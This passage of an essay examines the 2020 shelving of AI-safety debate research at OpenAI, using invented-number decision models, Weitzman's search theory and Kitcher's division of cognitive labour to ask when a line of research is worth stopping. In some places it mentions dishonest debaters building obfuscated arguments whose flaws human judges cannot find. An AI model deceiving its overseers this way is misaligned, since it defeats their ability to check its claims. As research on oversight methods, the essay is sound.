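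The OpenAI team was also unusually well placed to produce that set because it already had the puzzles, a way of selecting judges, experienced debaters and working software. A new group would have had to assemble all of these again. Spending a few months testing the arguments the team had already written would have preserved much of this value, and would have required perhaps a third of a researcher-year and some contractors' wages. Barnes would have given up a few months of strategy work and small experiments related to imitative generalisation. Given what is known of her work in early 2021, the testing looks like a better use of her time. A full year of further debates is harder to defend, especially if it had kept Christiano from starting ARC.

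Barnes raised the possibility that both choices were wrong. When the AXRP host asked how her line of research might do harm, she said it might look good in theory and in human experiments but prove impractical, in which case researchers should have spent the time making real models a little safer with whatever tricks worked. Saunders, Ouyang and their colleagues were doing something closer to that, and they would probably have done it whether or not the human debates continued.

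## When to shelve a line of alignment research

The OpenAI team had to choose between continuing to work on debate and switching to other work that looked better. Any team that runs into a serious objection to its method faces the same choice. A simple model shows what the right choice depends on, and the decision to stop in 2020 suggests some questions to ask before shelving a line of research.

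### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a team has one year now and one year later, and can spend one on debate and the other on a different project. Debate is worth *V* if it succeeds. Its chance of success is *p* now and *q* later, and *q* may be higher because language models will be better by then. The other project is worth *a*, and the team can do it only once. Later results count for less, so their value is multiplied by *d*, a number below 1. Restarting debate after a break also reduces the total value by *r*, in today's terms, because someone has to hire people, rebuild software and relearn what the old team knew.

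Continuing with debate now and doing the other project later is worth

pV + da

Shelving debate, doing the other project now and returning to debate later is worth

a + dqV − r

If V = 10, a = 3, d = 0.8, r = 0.5 and q = 0.5, shelving is worth 3 + 4 − 0.5 = 6.5 and continuing is worth 10p + 2.4. Continuing is therefore better only if p is above 0.41.

This assumes that the team will certainly return to research on debate. Suppose the chance is only 50%, and the later year is worth nothing if the team doesn't return. Shelving is then worth 4.75, and continuing is better if p is above 0.235.

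| Chance that debate is revived | Value of shelving | Continuing wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 4.75 | 0.235 |
| 25% | 3.875 | 0.148 |
| 0% | 3 | 0.06 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody in 2020 had good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows how much the decision to shelve a method depends on the chance that someone later revives it. A team that gives its method a 30% chance of success should shelve it if someone is certain to revive it, but continue if the chance of revival is only 50%.

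Assuming that the later year is otherwise worthless may overstate the effect. If the team could spend that year on another project worth 3, the threshold at even odds of revival would fall only to 0.355. Researchers with plenty of good ideas therefore lose less when a shelved project is never revived.

Shelving a line of research also makes sense only if waiting improves its chance of success. If q equals p and revival is certain, continuing is the better choice whenever p is above 0.05. Experiments that train models to debate were much more likely to succeed after a few years' wait, but a test of whether trained physicists could find the flaws in the team's arguments would have gone about as well in 2021 as in 2026.

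In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer (2025) traces the idea of treating research as an investment to the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who pointed out that hypotheses are plentiful and testing each one takes time, energy and money. Fischer proposes judging experiments by what we could learn from them, how likely we are to learn it and the resources they require. In a doctoral thesis, Nyrup developed Peirce's idea into a family of formal decision models.

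### Working on a method without trusting it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for instance when deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer, while pursuing it means working on it. As Fischer explains, Laudan wanted to understand how new theories get started, since they have nearly always passed fewer tests than the established ones. His answer was that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they don't yet accept.

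The same distinction applies to debate. The obfuscated arguments problem was a good reason not to accept debate as a way to check everything a model knows, but it wasn't enough on its own to decide whether to keep working on debate.

Laudan thought it was always rational to pursue whichever research tradition was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if a rival had solved more in total. By that test, debate did well in 2020. The December report by Barnes and Christiano describes seven faults in the rules and a repair for each, all from about a year and a half of work. Work on imitative generalisation, the proposal they turned to next, had hardly begun.

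But the eighth fault, which they couldn't repair, mattered more to them than the other seven together. Laudan's rule is misleading here unless someone decides how much weight to give each problem. Fischer makes this criticism of the rule in general, and considers it hardly any help in choosing between new projects in advance. In an earlier critique, *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), von Eckardt paid special attention to whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

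### Which project to try first

Economists have studied a version of this choice in which the order of trying the options matters. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company that is looking for a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one new process, even if it develops two.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
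| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest per period | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The best plan is to develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and worth more on average. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the company can still develop alpha if omega fails and never has to pay for it if omega succeeds.

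Weitzman's general rule gives each option a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would leave a searcher indifferent between taking it and trying the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest price first, and stops after finding something worth more than the price of every option left. In the example, the prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. How badly an option might turn out doesn't affect its place in the order, because the searcher can always move on. Long shots with large prizes therefore tend to go early.

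This is a respectable argument for what Barnes and Christiano did. Imitative generalisation was unlikely to work, but it might have reached knowledge that they thought debate never could, and if it failed, they or someone else could return to debate.

The argument depends on being able to return to a postponed option. Weitzman assumes that "a box could be opened at any time", where a box is an untried option. In his example, the company should start with alpha if there is even a 2% chance that the postponed process will no longer be available. The two plans are unusually close in value, so most real choices will be less sensitive to this risk, but the chance that a research team will break up is also far higher than 2%.

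Weitzman's model also assumes that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, which fits this case badly. He suggests that when options are related, it would be better, other things equal, to start with the one that reveals most about the rest. Obfuscated arguments threaten iterated amplification as well as debate, so finding out how common they are would have helped researchers choose among several methods. That was a reason to investigate them before setting debate aside.

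Weitzman also assumes the searcher keeps only the best option. But Barnes hoped to use debate within imitative generalisation, so progress on debate would have kept some value even if the newer method had succeeded.

### One team and a whole field

A team can be right to drop a method even when its whole field would be wrong to do so. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) shows why with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only guesswork would have succeeded, so the problem remains unsolved.

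Kitcher supposes that each method has some chance of success if enough people work on it, and that each additional person helps less than the one before. If n of N researchers use the better method, and the two methods can't both succeed, the chance that someone finds the answer is

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the most that each method could offer with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra people. The chance is highest when

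n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

if that gives a number between 0 and N.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.2 and k is 0.2. A field of 20 researchers does best with 13 on the better method and 7 on the worse one, which gives a 71% chance of success, compared with 59% if all 20 choose the better method. Two researchers do best by both choosing the better method, which gives them a 20% chance, compared with 15% if they split up. So even if debate was clearly the less promising method, two people could be right to leave it while a field of 20 should keep about a third of its people on it.

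Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. A single researcher has no reason to switch to such a method while it is neglected, because one person can't make it productive. Several researchers have to switch together, and he suggests that the head of a laboratory can arrange this. Debate came back in much this way, through groups led by Bowman at New York University and Irving at DeepMind.

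Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would require impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the calculations made it unreasonable for each of them to continue. He has the same view of Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly all chemists had given it up. Phlogiston, unlike drift, turned out to be wrong, but in both cases it was useful for a few people to keep defending a theory that most of their colleagues had rejected.

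Somebody has to be willing to do this work. Kitcher argues that ambition can help, since a researcher who wants a prize may prefer a method with fewer rivals. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, replies that institutions inside and outside science also help bring about a good division of labour, alongside the invisible hand. Both seem to have mattered for debate. Irving stayed with his own idea, and DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute each gave him a place to work on it.

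Kitcher's calculation requires estimates of how promising each method is, which he admits is an idealisation. *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a rival approach in which scientists begin without knowing what each line of research will yield and find out by exploring. Alignment research in 2020 looked more like this, which strengthens the case for leaving a few people on each method.

### Questions to ask before stopping

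A team can rarely put numbers into these models, but it can usually answer some questions that stand in for them:

1. Does the objection rule the method out, or only limit what it can do? A limit may leave most of the method's value, while a fatal objection brings p and q close to zero.
2. Has someone shown that the objection holds, or do people only suspect it?
3. Would the next experiment help to settle either of those questions? If not, another year may leave the team no better informed.
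4. Has the team written down what would make the work worth resuming? A stated condition makes revival more likely.
5. Will anyone else carry on? If so, the method can survive the team's departure.

Obfuscated arguments limit debate without ruling it out. Barnes and Christiano called the problem possibly "an important quantitative limitation". It came close to ruling out debate for their goal of learning everything a model knows, but not for the goal of usefully checking some of a model's plans. It was therefore a better reason for them to leave debate than for other people to.

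They had shown that such arguments can exist, but only suspected that a dishonest debater can usually build one in ordinary language. They wrote that there "might be fairly general dishonest strategies".

How much another experiment would have settled depends on which one the team would have run. More debates under improved rules would probably have settled little, but giving the existing arguments to trained physicists could have helped show how common the problem is.

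The model gives a rough value for such a test. Suppose the team thinks p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, and q is 0.5 in both cases. The average p is 0.35, below the threshold of 0.41, so without a test the team shelves debate and gets 6.5. If a test revealed the true p, the team would continue at 0.6, which is worth 8.4, and shelve debate at 0.1, for an average of 7.45. The test is therefore worth up to 0.95, which is what the team would get from just under four months of the other project, about as long as the physicists' test might have taken.

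A test has this value only if its result could change what the team does. Such a test was therefore worth less to Christiano, who would probably have moved on anyway, than to the people who later worked on debate. Fischer describes a "no-lose" experiment as one from which researchers learn a great deal whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, they broadly agreed that ruling it out would also advance the field. The debate test with physicists comes fairly close to this standard, though a reassuring result would have been weak evidence about AI models.

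The 2020 stop was handled badly in one respect, because the December report gave no condition for resuming work on debate. Barnes and Christiano recommended machine learning experiments, but they didn't propose returning to debate once language models improved. The closest they came to giving a condition was mentioning the search for a restricted class of arguments.

A single paragraph would have been enough to say that debate would deserve another look if trained physicists found most of the hidden flaws, if a theorist identified a class of arguments in which debaters can find flaws, or if language models could keep up an argument over several rounds. The team could also have asked somebody to check these conditions once a year. Models met the third condition by early 2024. The team had split up long before then, so the paragraph would mainly have helped people outside the team.

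The report preserved a lot, including the faults, the repairs and several worked arguments, which made debate easier to revive. The comments under it show some gaps that the team could have fixed without much difficulty while it was still together. One reader found that a linked document was private, and another reported a link that no longer opened. Someone asked whether the team could release its questions, arguments and counterclaims as a dataset, and the thread shows no reply. A commenter who was apparently one of the researchers promised a post about how the problem affects iterated amplification, but a later reader couldn't find it.

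Other people did continue working on debate, which was reasonable to expect at the time because Irving and Ngo were interested in it. There was no similar reason to expect work on the narrower question of whether obfuscated arguments are common, because the people best placed to answer it were leaving.

Someone was therefore likely to revive debate in general, but unlikely to revive the one experiment that could have shown how serious the objection was. On the invented figures, continuing requires a 41% chance of success when revival is likely, and one not much above 6% when it is unlikely. The threshold for the physicists' test would differ because the test would have been worth less than a working method of debate. But the team had much less reason to leave that test to others than to leave debate to them.

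### How much one case can show

One episode proves little. These questions come partly from the 2020 stop, so they naturally pick out its weak points. Debate is also unusual because its inventor kept working on it and several well-funded groups took it up. Abandoned ideas that nobody revived leave fewer papers, and someone who studied only debate would probably be too optimistic about revival.

Some of the reasons behind the questions come from outside debate, however. The importance of revival follows from simple arithmetic, and Weitzman and Kitcher wrote about other subjects decades earlier.

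Continental drift is a second case, and it shows that experts can misjudge an objection with great confidence. A geologist in 1930 who asked whether the objection to the theory was fatal, and whether anyone had shown that it held, would have had good reason to answer yes to both, but would have been wrong to give up on the theory. Du Toit and a few others protected the theory by continuing to work on it. This suggests giving the most weight to whether anyone else will carry on the research, because if someone will, mistakes about the other questions do less damage.

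A better test would use a few dozen shelved lines of research, in alignment and elsewhere. Judges who don't know what happened later would answer the five questions for each one, using only documents from the time it was shelved. Researchers could then check whether the answers predicted which decisions people came to regret. Iterated amplification would be a natural case to include. A reader commenting on the December report asked whether the obfuscated argument was the main reason interest in amplification had fallen so much over three years, and nobody in the thread seems to have answered.
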